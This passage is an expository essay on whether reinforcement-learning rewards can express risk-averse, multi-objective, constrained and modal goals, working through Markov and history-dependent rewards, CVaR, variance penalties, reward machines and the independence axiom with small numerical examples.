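Abel and colleagues anticipated the objection that these failures come from requiring the reward to be Markov. The objection is right about the cook but not the guard robot. They gave three reasons for the requirement. Markov rewards are standard in the field. They also match how economists and biologists treat reward, as the immediate worth of something, such as the cost of a solar panel. Lastly, an agent may be unable to learn from a reward that depends on the whole history, because the number of possible histories grows so quickly with their length.

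If we drop the requirement, the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are enough for a preference to have a matching reward, namely the change in utility at each step. When step t follows history h, this reward is

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

where u is the utility of a history. Over three steps, the rewards add up to

[u(t₁) − u(ε)] + [u(t₁·t₂) − u(t₁)] + [u(t₁·t₂·t₃) − u(t₁·t₂)]

where ε is the empty history. Every intermediate utility appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. What remains is u(t₁·t₂·t₃) − u(ε), and if we set u(ε) = 0, the return of any run is its utility. The reward therefore expresses the whole ranking and not only the best option.

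In the cook's case, a day with two different dishes has a utility of 1, and every other history has a utility of 0. The reward is then 0 at lunch, and at dinner it is 1 if the dish differs from lunch and 0 otherwise.

The rewards add up to u only if there is no discount. If Bob discounts by γ at each step, Alice can cancel the effect by dividing the reward at step k by γᵏ⁻¹, but then she also has to keep count of the steps.

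### Adding the running total to the state

An owner with square-root utility does not need to remember everything. The utility of a run in the game with two coin flips depends only on the total number of points, so it is enough to add the running total to the state. The reward for each step is then

√(new total) − √(old total)

This reward is Markov in the augmented state, because both totals are part of the latest step. The first flip earns an average of 1.58 whatever the agent does later. The rewards for the second step are:

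| Points so far | Choice | Possible rewards | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Safe | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0 | Gamble | 0 or 3.16 | 1.58 |
| 10 | Safe | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 10 | Gamble | 0 or 1.31 | 0.65 |

An agent that maximizes its expected return plays safe when it has 0 points and gambles when it has 10, as the owner wants. This policy has an expected return of 2.91, compared with 2.87 for always playing safe and 2.70 for always gambling.

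The same method solves the market stall problem. The first £100 day now earns a reward of 10 and the second earns 4.1. The plan that leaves either £200 or nothing has an expected return of 7.1, while the plan that always leaves £100 has a return of 10, so the program chooses the reliable plan.

In both cases the agent is still risk-neutral in the sum of its rewards, but it is risk-averse in points or pounds because that sum is now a concave function of them. The fifth axiom is no longer an obstacle, since gambling while holding 10 points and gambling while holding none now count as different steps, so their rewards can differ.

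Bowling and colleagues say that augmenting the state in this way also handles their own example of a risk-sensitive goal. But the agent must be able to observe the added information. Suppose Alice gives the rewards in the table but Bob does not know his total. To him, the safe option yields 2.00 or 0.58 at random, an average of 1.29, and the gamble averages 1.12. He will therefore play safe both times, and his expected return will be 2.87 instead of 2.91.

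If the owner cares about a discounted total, the agent can keep a slightly different number, which Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, call the stock. They credit the idea to Bäuerle and Ott, who used it in 2011 for a measure of risk that concentrates on the worst outcomes. After each step, the agent adds the latest points to the stock and divides the result by the discount:

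new stock = (old stock + points)/γ

With γ = 0.9, an agent that starts with nothing and collects 10 points has a stock of 11.1, because 10 points now add as much to the discounted total as 11.1 points one step later. If it then collects another 10, the stock plus the new points is 21.1. Multiplying by 0.9 gives 19, which is the discounted total of the whole run, 10 + 0.9 × 10.

The stock plus the discounted points still to come therefore equals the original total divided by γᵗ, where t is the number of steps so far. With square-root utility, this division multiplies the expected utility of every lottery by the same number, so their ranking doesn't change and the agent can choose well knowing only the state and its stock. With exponential utility, dividing all the totals can change which lottery is better, so the agent also has to keep track of the number of steps.

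### Objectives with different discounts

Memory is also necessary when an agent serves several objectives that discount the future at different rates. Pitis, Bailey and Ba connect this to procrastination in *Rational Multi-Objective Agents Must Admit Non-Markov Reward Representations*. They assume the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and dynamic consistency, which means that an agent ranks plans the same way before and after it takes a step. They also assume Pareto indifference, which means that an agent is indifferent between two options if they rank equally on every one of its objectives.

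Suppose a student chooses each day between work and play. A day of work is worth 1 and a day of play is worth 1.2, but the student discounts work by a factor of 0.9 a day and play by a factor of 0.5. Today, play is better. Tomorrow, work is worth 0.9 and play only 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. Three days from now, work is worth 0.9³ = 0.729 and play 1.2 × 0.5³ = 0.15. The best plan is therefore to play today and work every day from tomorrow.

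If the student applies the same values each morning, they will make the same plan every day and never do any work. Judged from the first day, playing forever is worth only 1.2/(1 − 0.5) = 2.4, while working every day is worth 10 and playing once and then working forever is worth 1.2 + 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 10.2.

To carry out the plan, the student has to multiply the weight on play, relative to work, by 0.5/0.9 each day, so it falls from 1 on the first day to 0.56 and then 0.31. A reward that depends only on the latest step cannot change the weight this way, since the student's situation and options are the same every day. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) proves a general version of this result. If Markov rewards may have different discounts, no Markov rule can combine them in a way that satisfies the axioms. Pitis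 instead lets the weights depend on the history, which takes only one additional parameter for each objective.

This solution treats the first day as special. After ten days the weight on play is less than 0.3% of the weight on work. That may suit a student who wants to keep a resolution. But if the objectives belong to different people, whoever is more impatient soon loses nearly all influence over the agent. On the tenth day, that person may object to weights they accepted on the first. Someone who takes this objection seriously could reject dynamic consistency instead.

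### Reward machines and other forms of memory

The running total and the weights on objectives are both numbers, but other goals need only a few facts about the past, which a reward machine can store. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) defines a reward machine as a finite set of machine states with two rules. One rule determines how each step in the environment changes the machine's state, and the other determines which reward function applies during that change.

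A machine with three states (undecided, clockwise and counterclockwise) is enough for the robot that should go around the block. The robot's first move switches the machine from undecided to the direction of that move, and the machine stays in that state. From then on, each move in that direction earns 1 and any other move earns 0. The reward is Markov again if the robot can observe the machine's state as well as its own position. The machine for the owner who needs only fifty cans must have 51 states, one for each number of cans from 0 to 50.

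Rens and Raskin (2020), in *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs*, use a similar device called a Mealy machine, which converts a sequence of observations and actions into a sequence of rewards. They have in mind tasks in which an agent should receive a reward only after completing a series of earlier tasks.

A neural network can also store information about the past. *Detecting Hidden Triggers* (2024) mentions agents that receive several successive frames of a video game at once, and networks that summarize the history as they go. It is hard to tell what such a network has stored, or why a reward depends on it, whereas a designer can see exactly which events change the reward in a small machine.

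A designer can also add the missing facts to the state directly. Bowling and colleagues report that *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) resolves the example that requires a different action in each state, using a simple procedure for constructing states. In the cook's case, the state at dinner would have to include what was for lunch.

A reward machine has finitely many states, so it cannot track a running total with no upper bound, although an agent can store that total as a single number. Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of specifying objectives and found that reward machines can express everything Markov rewards can, but that some of the other methods can express objectives reward machines cannot.

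### The cost of a larger state

The number of cases an agent has to learn about depends on what it has to remember. With four states and three actions, there are up to 12¹⁰ histories of ten steps, or about 62 billion. If each step brings in a whole number of points from 0 to 10, there are at most 101 running totals after ten steps, and so at most 404 combinations of state and total. An agent could learn the value of each combination, but it could never experience more than a tiny fraction of the histories.

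Even a small addition to the state can slow learning. With a count of up to fifty cans, the can-collecting robot has 102 states instead of two. If it learns a separate value for each one, it has to learn that searching on a low battery is risky when it has 3 cans, then learn it again for 4. A neural network can reduce this problem by treating similar totals alike. Ávila Pires and colleagues trained an agent of this kind to play the video game Pong, and the same trained agent could reach different target scores specified through the stock. This suggests that keeping a running total is practical, at least in a game of that size.

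Some goals depend on too much of the past for a short summary to capture. Bowling and colleagues note that even the designer may lack the memory to calculate the reward for such goals. The existence of a matching reward is then of little practical help.

### Whether a reward with memory is what Sutton meant

Sutton's wording doesn't rule out memory. He asks for a scalar signal that the agent receives, and a designer who counts cans can still send one number per step.

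Sutton and Barto's textbook definition of a state also supports this reading, because it requires the state and action to determine the probabilities of the next reward as well as the next state. If the fifty-first can earns nothing, a state without the can count doesn't determine those reward probabilities, so it is not Markov by their definition. Adding the count makes the state Markov without changing the framework.

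The objection is that unlimited memory leaves the hypothesis with little content. Bowling and colleagues observe that the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are then enough to make it trivially true. The phrase "cumulative sum" adds nothing, because Alice could give the whole utility as a single reward at the end of the run. The practical argument for reward also weakens, because storing one value for each state saves nothing if the state includes the entire history.

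A running total avoids most of this difficulty, since the agent can still forget everything else about the past. It is therefore reasonable to say that the reward hypothesis, as Sutton worded it, allows for risk aversion about a total. But this defence works only if the designer can choose the state. Abel and colleagues assume that the environment and its states are fixed before Alice chooses a reward. Under that assumption, she cannot express risk aversion about a total.

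## Objectives that no reward can reproduce

A reward that depends on the whole history can assign any utility to any trajectory, but the agent still maximizes expected return, which is an average. Suppose two lotteries have expected returns of 2 and 6. If the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between them, its expected return is 4, no matter how the rewards depend on history. Expected return is linear in the probabilities, so a mixture of two lotteries can't be better than both or worse than both.

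Some goals violate independence, continuity or both, so no utility function or reward reproduces their ranking of all lotteries. Skalse and Abate conclude in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that careful reward design is sometimes not enough, and that designers then need a different training method. In many of these cases, a reward can still rank the right policy first, even though it ranks some of the others wrongly.

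### A penalty on variance

One way to make an agent cautious is to score each policy by its mean total minus c times the variance (the average squared distance from the mean), where c sets the strength of the penalty. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, the agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses to receive 0 or 1. If the two chance results are equally likely, the policies compare as follows.

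| Policy | Total | Mean | Variance | Score with c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the opposite of the first result | Always 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always take 1 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Always take 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Repeat the first result | 0 or 2 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

Always taking 1 scores 1.5 − 0.25c. Hedging, which means taking the opposite of the first result, scores 1 for any c, so it is best when c exceeds 2.

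Bowling and colleagues trace the problem to their fifth axiom and say that adding information to the state solves it. If the state records the first result, a reward of 1 for taking the opposite and 0 for repeating it makes hedging the best policy. But the variance penalty also violates independence. With c = 3, a sure 1 scores 1 and a sure 0 scores 0. If we mix each equally with a sure 0, the first becomes an even chance of 1 or 0, which scores 0.5 − 3 × 0.25 = −0.25. The second is still a sure 0, so the ranking reverses, and an owner with this goal would turn down a free, even chance of winning a point.

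The same thing can happen within the game. Suppose the agent takes 1 after a 0, and takes another 1 after a 1 with probability 2/3. This policy is a mixture of hedging and always taking 1. Its total is 2 with probability 1/3 and otherwise 1, so its mean is 4/3, its variance is 2/9, and its score is 2/3. Both policies in the mixture score higher, and no expected reward can rank the mixture below both. Adding memory is therefore enough to recover the best policy here, but not the whole ranking.

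### The worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst outcomes, such as the worst half or the worst 5%. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) describes it as a widely used measure of risk.

In the earlier game, the agent receives 0 or 10 points by chance and then chooses between a sure 4 and a coin flip for 0 or 10. Suppose the owner wants the average of the worst half of the totals to be as high as possible. Runs that begin with a 0 end with at most 10 points and the others with at least 10, so the runs that begin with a 0 are the worst half. Their average is 5 if the agent gambles and 4 if it plays safe, so at the start of the game the agent plans to gamble after a 0. But once the 0 has come, the worst half of the coin flip is the losing half, with an average of 0. If the agent applies the criterion again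 at this point, it prefers the sure 4 and abandons its plan.

*Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (Ruszczyński and Zhang, 2025) defines a condition that rules this out, called time consistency. If two plans bring the same result now, and one is at least as good as the other in every situation that may follow, it must also be at least as good now. CVaR of the total violates this condition. For example, one plan is to always gamble, and another is to play safe after a 0 but gamble after a 10. The second plan is better after a 0 and identical after a 10, yet its value at the start is 4, while the value of always gambling is 5.

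This also violates independence. The sure 4 scores 4 and the coin flip scores 0, but when each is mixed equally with a sure 10, the mixture containing the coin flip scores 5 and the one containing the sure 4 scores only 4.

### Finding a threshold first

An agent can still find the best policy for CVaR by maximizing an expected utility. For the worst fraction α of totals X,

CVaR(X) = max over η of { η − E[max(η − X, 0)]/α }

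where η is a threshold and the expectation is the average shortfall below it. The best threshold is the total that separates the worst outcomes from the rest. In the game it is 10, so the value of a policy is 10 minus twice its average shortfall. Always gambling falls 10 points short one time in four, for an average shortfall of 2.5 and a value of 5. Always playing safe falls 6 points short half the time, for an average of 3 and a value of 4.

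Once we know the threshold, minimizing the average shortfall is the same as maximizing the expected value of the total capped at 10 points. A reward equal to the change in the capped total expresses this objective, if the state includes the running total. The agent also keeps to its plan, because after a 0 the gamble still has a capped average of 5, while the safe option has 4.

But the threshold depends on the environment. If the first result is 10 or 20 instead of 0 or 10, every run reaches 10 points, and a reward capped at 10 gives every policy the same value. The right threshold is now 20. In general, the designer has to solve the problem for each possible threshold and keep the best result. Ávila Pires and colleagues do this by choosing the agent's starting stock. In the original game, the agent would start with −10 points, as if in debt, and try to minimize the average debt that remains.

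The variance penalty works in a similar way. The variance is the smallest average squared distance from any fixed number m, so

mean − c × variance = max over m of E[X − c(X − m)²]

In the game from Bowling and colleagues with c = 3, the best policy always ends with a total of 1, so m is 1. Totals of 0, 1 and 2 then have utilities of −3, 1 and −1. Hedging has the highest expected utility, 1, but always taking 1 has an expected utility of 0 instead of its true score of 0.75. The formula becomes an ordinary expected utility only when m is fixed, and then it gives the true score only for policies whose mean is m.

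This is good enough for a designer who knows the environment and can find the best policy in it. Skalse and Abate argue that designers usually can't do this in complex environments, such as those in robotics. The reward then has to rank the imperfect policies that training might produce.

### Limits on an average

In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent maximizes one expected total while keeping others within limits. For example, a delivery van might have to deliver as many parcels as possible while keeping its average fuel use within an allowance. Szepesvári's *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) suggests that the problems people want to solve are often easiest to specify with several objectives like these. Bowling and colleagues report that Szepesvári showed such a problem generally cannot be turned into an ordinary one with a single reward.

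Suppose the van has three policies, and its average fuel balance must not be negative.

| Policy | Reward | Fuel balance |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 3 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 1 |

A is better than B, because B breaks the limit. Mixing A equally with C gives a reward of 0.5 and a balance of 0.5, while mixing B equally with C gives a reward of 1.5 and a balance of 0. Both mixtures are within the limit, so the one with B is better because its reward is higher. This reverses the preference between A and B, which violates independence.

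Continuity fails too. Suppose a fourth policy, D, has a reward of 2 and a balance of 0. D is better than A, and A is better than B. Continuity requires some mixture of D and B to be exactly as good as A, but every mixture breaks the limit, however small the chance of B, and so is worse than A.

Here, adding a weighted fuel term to the reward cannot single out even the best policy. If the van has only A, B and C, its best option is to toss a fair coin between B and C, for an average reward of 1.5. A designer could try adding 1.5 to the reward for each unit of fuel balance. B and C are then both worth 1.5, and A is worth 1. The coin toss is now among the best options, but so is always choosing B, which exceeds the van's fuel allowance. Any other weight would make either B or C strictly better than the coin toss.

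Shakerinava and colleagues also point out that, unlike in ordinary problems, the best policy that depends only on the current state may change with how often the agent starts in each state. This happens because fuel the van saves on one kind of trip becomes available for another.

These difficulties arise because the limit applies to average fuel use. If it applied to every run, the designer could record the remaining fuel in the state and rule out any action that would use more than that.

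### Several objectives

Limiting an average is a different goal from limiting every run, and the same distinction applies whenever we combine several objectives. For example, the robot's first policy scores 10 for cleanliness and 0 for quiet, its second scores 0 and 10, and its third scores 4 and 4. Its owner wants the lower of the two scores to be as high as possible. If the robot tosses a coin to choose between the first two policies, one score is 0 in every run, so the lower score averages 0. But each score averages 5 across runs, so the lower of the two averages is 5, which is higher than the third policy's 4.

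A reward at the end of the run equal to the lower score expresses the first version of the goal. No reward expresses the second version, because under that version the coin toss is better than both policies it mixes. The second version may suit an owner who lives with the robot every day and doesn't mind if it is sometimes loud and sometimes messy. For a robot that does a single important job, the first version seems closer to what people usually want.

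Skalse and Abate study the second kind of goal, which ranks policies by their expected returns on several Markov rewards. They prove that a single Markov reward can give the same ranking only if the goal is equivalent to maximizing a weighted sum of the original rewards. A single Markov reward therefore cannot reproduce the goals of maximizing the lowest expected return, maximizing the number of expected returns that reach a threshold, maximizing one expected return within a limit on another, or giving one expected return absolute priority over the others. The only exceptions are trivial cases, such as a limit that every policy meets.

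A short argument extends this to rewards with memory, as long as the agent can toss a coin at the start and remember the result. If two policies have the same expected return on every objective, they are equally good under the goal, so the single reward must give them the same value. That value therefore depends only on the expected returns. Mixing two policies averages both their expected returns and their values, so the value must be a weighted sum of the expected returns, plus a constant. Skalse and Abate compare their theorem to a 1955 result by John Harsanyi, which has a similar indifference condition. If a group is indifferent whenever all its members are, and the group and its members all maximize expected utility, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

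A designer can also keep the rewards separate. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, counts a policy as acceptable if its expected return on each reward reaches a minimum. For example, the cook should serve one fish dish and one meat dish, in either order. One reward can add 1 for each fish dish, with a minimum of 1, and another can subtract 1 for each fish dish, with a minimum of −1. Both acceptable menus meet both minimums, and each of the other two menus misses one. No single Markov reward could make only the two acceptable menus tie for best.

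Miura proves that this method can separate any acceptable deterministic policies from any unacceptable ones, provided no acceptable policy takes each action in each state exactly as often as an unacceptable one. It needs at most one reward for each unacceptable policy. The method can fail with random policies. A cook who tosses a coin before each meal serves one fish dish a day on average and meets both minimums, but half the time lunch and dinner are the same. No number of Markov rewards can exclude this cook, who serves fish at each meal exactly as often as an equal mixture of the two acceptable menus would. A single reward can exclude the cook if it depends on what was served at lunch.

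Other goals concern how often the agent visits each state. Suppose a security robot should divide its time equally between two rooms, and the penalty is the squared difference between its average share of time in the first room and one half. The penalty is 0.25 if the robot always stays in one room and zero if it divides its time equally. This objective is convex because the penalty curves upwards as the share moves away from one half. No fixed reward for being in each room expresses the goal, because the robot would stay in the room with the higher reward, or be indifferent if the rewards were equal. One way to minimize the penalty is to keep changing the reward during training, so that the room the robot has visited less always has the higher reward. The average of the successive policies can then approach an equal division of time.

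### Absolute priority

Goals that give one objective absolute priority violate continuity but can satisfy independence. For example, giving each policy a single number cannot represent a goal that puts safety first and speed second. If it could, a fast policy and a slow one at each level of safety from 0 to 1 would have different numbers, with a gap between them. Because safety comes first, the gaps for different safety levels could not overlap, so each would contain a different fraction. This is impossible because there are more levels of safety than fractions.

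In 1954 Melvin Hausner proved that if we drop continuity and keep the other three axioms, utility becomes a list of numbers, and we compare two lists by the first entry where they differ. Shakerinava and colleagues show that two numbers are enough when a single disaster is so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every lottery without it, and preferences between safe lotteries satisfy continuity. The first number then measures the probability of avoiding the disaster, and the second measures everything else.

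With the memorylessness axiom, both numbers can be calculated one step at a time. Let s be the probability that the rest of the run is safe, and let v be its second number. If a safe step has a reward r and a multiplier γ, adding it at the beginning leaves s unchanged, and the second number becomes

s × r + γ × v

The probability s appears because a run that ends in disaster adds nothing to the second number, whatever it earned beforehand. For example, if r = 10, s = 0.9, v = 5 and γ = 1, the new second number is 14.

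In an illustration by Shakerinava and colleagues, an agent has a 0.1 probability of disaster each time it leaves certain states. From one state, it gives up a high reward to take a safer route, but from another, both routes are equally safe, so it takes the one with more reward.

These goals are easier to pursue than limits on averages. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that every finite environment has a deterministic policy that depends only on the state and is best from every starting point. The theorem assumes that every multiplier is below 1, so it does not directly cover the safety-first case, where the multiplier on the probability of safety is exactly 1. For tasks with a fixed number of steps, the agent can still work backwards from the end, comparing safety first and reward second.

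The main drawback is the goal's strictness. Even someone who crosses a street for a £10 note doesn't put safety first in this sense. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that such goals are appropriate only in cases where no trade-off is acceptable, and that these cases may not be common.

### What the agent could have done

A designer may also care about what the agent could do, even if it never does it. One of Skalse and Abate's examples is the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state". The agent doesn't have to go back, but it must not do anything that makes returning impossible. They call tasks like this modal, after the philosophical term for what is possible or necessary.

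Suppose a robot is told to make sure it can always leave the room it is in. It enters a room and stays there. In one building the door locks behind it, and in another the door stays open. The robot's history can be the same in both buildings, but it has followed the instruction only in the second. A reward that depends only on the history can't distinguish the two cases, even if it uses the whole history. The goal is not a ranking of lotteries over histories, so the difficulty doesn't come from the independence or continuity axioms.

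Skalse and Abate prove that for any modal task and any given environment, some Markov reward ranks policies the same way the task does. If the designer knows which doors in a building lock, for example, the reward can penalize going through them. But no single reward works in every environment unless the task only nominally depends on what is possible. Skalse and Abate consider this a serious limitation when the environment is unfamiliar. A possible remedy is for the agent to learn how the environment works and calculate the reward from what it has learned. The designer would then specify a rule for producing rewards instead of a reward.

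Modal goals could make agents safer when conditions change. A robot trained in a simulation only to avoid accidents may go very close to danger, because it never slipped in the simulation. If its goal is to avoid any state from which an accident could quickly follow, small errors in the simulation matter less. Skalse and Abate also connect modal goals to research on avoiding side effects, such as changes the agent cannot undo.

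### Calculating the best policy

Dynamic programming works backwards from the last step. Marthe and colleagues proved that storing the whole distribution of total future reward for each state, instead of one number, does not extend the range of criteria it can optimize exactly. If the task has a fixed number of steps and no discount, the only continuous criteria for which the method always finds the best policy are the mean, exponential utility, and criteria equivalent to them.

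For example, when the algorithm applies the worst-half criterion to the game with two coin flips, it chooses the sure 4 after a 0, so its policy is worth 4 instead of 5. With a variance penalty of c = 3 in the game from Bowling and colleagues, it takes 1 both times and scores 0.75 instead of 1.

The proof uses two conditions. The criterion must satisfy independence, because the algorithm chooses an action in each state without considering what happens in the others. The criterion's ranking must also stay the same when every total rises by the same amount, because the algorithm doesn't know what the agent has already collected. A continuous criterion that satisfies independence is equivalent to an expected utility, and only linear and exponential utilities also meet the second condition. This agrees with the exponential exception for Markov rewards.

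Evaluating a given policy is easier than finding the best one. If the agent receives x now and a random total Y later, the average squared total is x² + 2xE[Y] + E[Y²]. An algorithm that stores the averages of Y and Y² can therefore calculate the variance exactly. To evaluate CVaR, an algorithm generally has to approximate the distribution, for example by storing N points of it. Marthe and colleagues prove that the resulting error is at most proportional to the square of the number of steps, divided by N. They tested this on a chain of 70 steps with 1,000 points, and the errors grew with the number of steps as the theorem predicts.

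Adding the running total to the state avoids the second condition, since the state then includes what the agent has collected. Ávila Pires and colleagues combine this with storing whole distributions. Their method can handle expected utilities, CVaR and some problems with constraints. It can also keep several totals near a target, much as an animal regulates its food and water. They show that it can optimize some objectives that ordinary dynamic programming cannot, even when both use the running total. Abel and Ho mention that this approach makes it easier to express the goal of keeping a total within a given range. According to Marthe and colleagues, algorithms that extend the state in this way need much more computation.

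The amount of memory needed depends on the preference. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) constructs the smallest memory that allows step-by-step evaluation, for preferences that satisfy dynamic consistency and several other axioms. The construction merges two histories if they end in the same state, are equally good with any continuation, and remain so after every further step. For the owner who needs only fifty soda cans, robots with fifty and sixty cans can share a memory state, but robots with ten and twenty need different ones.

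Another approach is to apply a measure of risk at every step instead of to the final total. Ruszczyński and Zhang explain that, under some standard conditions, every time-consistent measure has this form. The agent assigns a risk-adjusted value to each state at the last step, then uses those values to assess the step before, and continues back to the first step. In the game with two coin flips, the worst-half criterion at the second step values the sure 4 at 4 and the gamble at 0. The agent therefore plans to take the sure 4 and still prefers it when the time comes.

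The resulting number is harder to interpret and can reflect extreme caution. Suppose an agent flips ten fair coins and receives 1 point for each head. The worst half of its totals averages about 3.8 points. But if we average over only the worst half of outcomes at each step, each coin is worth 0, so all ten are worth 0. The agent would get that total only if every coin landed tails, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024.

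Ruszczyński and Zhang propose a milder measure that is easier to learn. It is the expected value of the worst of a few randomly drawn next states. With two draws, a chance p of winning 10 points is worth 10p² instead of 10p, because both draws have to be wins. This is still nonlinear in the probabilities, so no reward reproduces it. With two draws, their bound on the agent's losses while learning includes a factor that doubles with each step added to the task, so the bound is useful mainly for short tasks.

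### Comparing ways to specify a goal

Subramani and colleagues compared each of their 17 ways of specifying goals with every other. They count one as at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. The policies may be random but can depend only on the current state. Several of the methods are more general than Markov rewards but still cannot express some rankings.

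| What the designer specifies | A goal it cannot express |
|---|---|
| A logical formula that is true or false of each run | A strict ranking of three deterministic policies in a deterministic environment |
| The long-run average reward | A preference about what happens only at the beginning |
| A reward machine with a constant discount | Never entering a room, with every policy that eventually enters it equally bad |
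| Any utility of the whole trajectory | Making an event at least 50% likely, with no preference for higher probabilities |
| Any function of several expected returns | Absolute priority for one objective over another |

A reward machine cannot express the objective in the room example because its expected return changes only gradually as the policy changes. In an endless run, an agent that has even a tiny fixed probability of entering the room at each step will eventually enter it, so a small change in the policy turns complete success into complete failure.

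The 50% example again shows why it matters whether a function applies to each run or to the average over runs. If a utility is higher for trajectories that contain the event, a 90% chance of the event always scores higher than a 60% chance, whereas a function of the probability itself can give both the same value.

Subramani and colleagues also include a method that rewards the agent for how it randomizes. This method can make tossing a coin between two actions the only optimal policy, which an ordinary Markov reward cannot. For any two methods among this one and the first three in the table, each can express some goals that the other cannot. A designer who switches from Markov rewards to a more specialized method may therefore lose the ability to express some goals while gaining the ability to express others.

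Some of the results depend on very permissive definitions. For example, an arbitrary function of a single discounted return is as expressive as an arbitrary utility of the whole trajectory. This is because one can choose rewards and a discount that give every trajectory a different return, then define the function to map each return to its trajectory's utility. The function may have to jump wildly between nearly equal returns, so it is no use as a measure of risk. Similarly, using several expected returns is fully expressive only with a separate reward for each combination of state, action and next state, which means 48 rewards for four states and three actions.

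The comparison also assumes a constant discount, so it leaves out the varying discounts that make exponential utility expressible. It does not measure how hard each kind of goal is to optimize, although Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive methods are impractical in general.

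## Whether risk aversion toward reward is a reasonable goal

Skalse and Abate argue in *The Reward Hypothesis is False* that the hypothesis fails because Markov rewards cannot express risk aversion, which they consider a natural and intuitive goal. A defender can accept all their theorems and still argue that risk aversion toward reward is confused or irrational, in which case a hypothesis about goals loses little by leaving it out.

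### Reward as utility and reward as quantity

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* introduces risk aversion with an example about money. Someone who cared only about the average payoff would prefer a 50% chance of $2,000,000 to a certain $900,000. Most people would take the $900,000, partly because $2,000,000 is less than twice as good to them as $900,000. A utility function that is concave in dollars can express this preference, but Markov rewards can't express the same risk aversion toward return.

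A defender can reply that the reward should have measured the benefit from the start. A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility already includes the person's attitude to risk, so applying a concave function to it counts the same caution twice. For example, an owner with square-root utility would accept £25 instead of an even chance of £0 or £100. If a designer takes the square root again, the agent will accept as little as £6.25 instead of the same gamble, which is far more cautious than the owner wants.

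This reply is correct if the return is the utility of the whole trajectory. But a reward often counts a good, such as points, pounds or lives, and then risk aversion toward the return doesn't count anything twice. A rescue service might prefer saving four people for certain to an even chance of saving ten or none. We can dispute that preference, but it is about lives and doesn't rest on a confusion about utility.

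Combining the two readings, by calling each step's reward a utility and then adding the rewards up, requires a further assumption that needs its own defence, because choices between gambles on a single day don't determine how that day combines with others. Suppose each day is either good or bad. Since there are only two outcomes, we can give a good day a utility of 1 and a bad day 0, whatever the person's attitude to risk. For a pair of days, we can likewise give two good days a utility of 1 and two bad days 0. If both days count equally, adding them up means that one good day and one bad day must have a utility of 0.5. But someone who would rather have one good day for certain than an even chance of two or none gives that outcome a utility above 0.5, say 0.7. This doesn't count their caution twice, because the single-day utilities contained no information about pairs of days.

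### The case for independence

The best-known challenge to independence is a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) presents them as lotteries with 100 tickets.

| Lottery | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| B | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
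| C | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |

Many people prefer B to A because B is certain, but prefer C to D because C offers a much larger prize with a slightly lower chance of winning. A and B differ only if the ticket is between 90 and 100, and C and D differ in exactly the same way. Independence therefore requires anyone who prefers B to A to also prefer D to C.

Some defenders of expected utility reply that the prizes don't fully describe the outcomes. Winning nothing after turning down a certain million might be more painful than winning nothing in a lottery where that was likely anyway. If so, the zeros in A and C are different outcomes, and the choices may be consistent with independence. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* objects that someone could care only about the money and still make these choices.

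The main argument for independence concerns what someone with Allais's preferences does when they choose later. Suppose Frieda has these preferences but chooses only after learning whether the ticket is between 90 and 100. If it is, she faces the same options in both problems, a certain million or a 10 in 11 chance of five million. If she prefers the certain million, she ends up with lottery D in the second problem, although beforehand she would have chosen C. She would therefore pay a small fee beforehand to be bound to C, even though she could have C for nothing by keeping to her plan.

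In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond turned this into a general argument. He required that people choose what they most prefer at each point, anticipating their later choices, and that they end up with what they would have chosen if they had decided everything in advance. Given some technical assumptions, only people who maximize expected utility can always meet both requirements.

Bowling and colleagues propose a related axiom, Sequential Consistency. Let C[h → A] be the lottery C with everything that follows history h replaced by A. The axiom requires that h followed by A is better than h followed by B if and only if C[h → A] is better than C[h → B]. The best continuation of a history should therefore not depend on whether the history has already happened or is only one of several possibilities. They describe a similar inconsistency in which someone prefers $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100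 days, but takes the $100 on the hundredth day.

Frieda's preferences violate Sequential Consistency, which Independence implies and which Bowling and colleagues think is much harder to reject than Independence. Let h be the announcement that her ticket is between 90 and 100. Under Sequential Consistency, preferring B to A in advance requires the certain million to be better after h, while preferring C to D requires the gamble to be better after h. The axiom is therefore unlikely to persuade anyone who finds her preferences reasonable.

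Sequential Consistency still helps separate two kinds of risk aversion. It allows a preference to depend on what has happened, but not on what might have happened instead. An owner can therefore become bolder after winning 10 points without violating it. Wanting the best average over the worst half of outcomes does violate it, because the other half still matters to the owner after they know it won't occur. Limits on average fuel use violate it for a similar reason.

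### The case against independence

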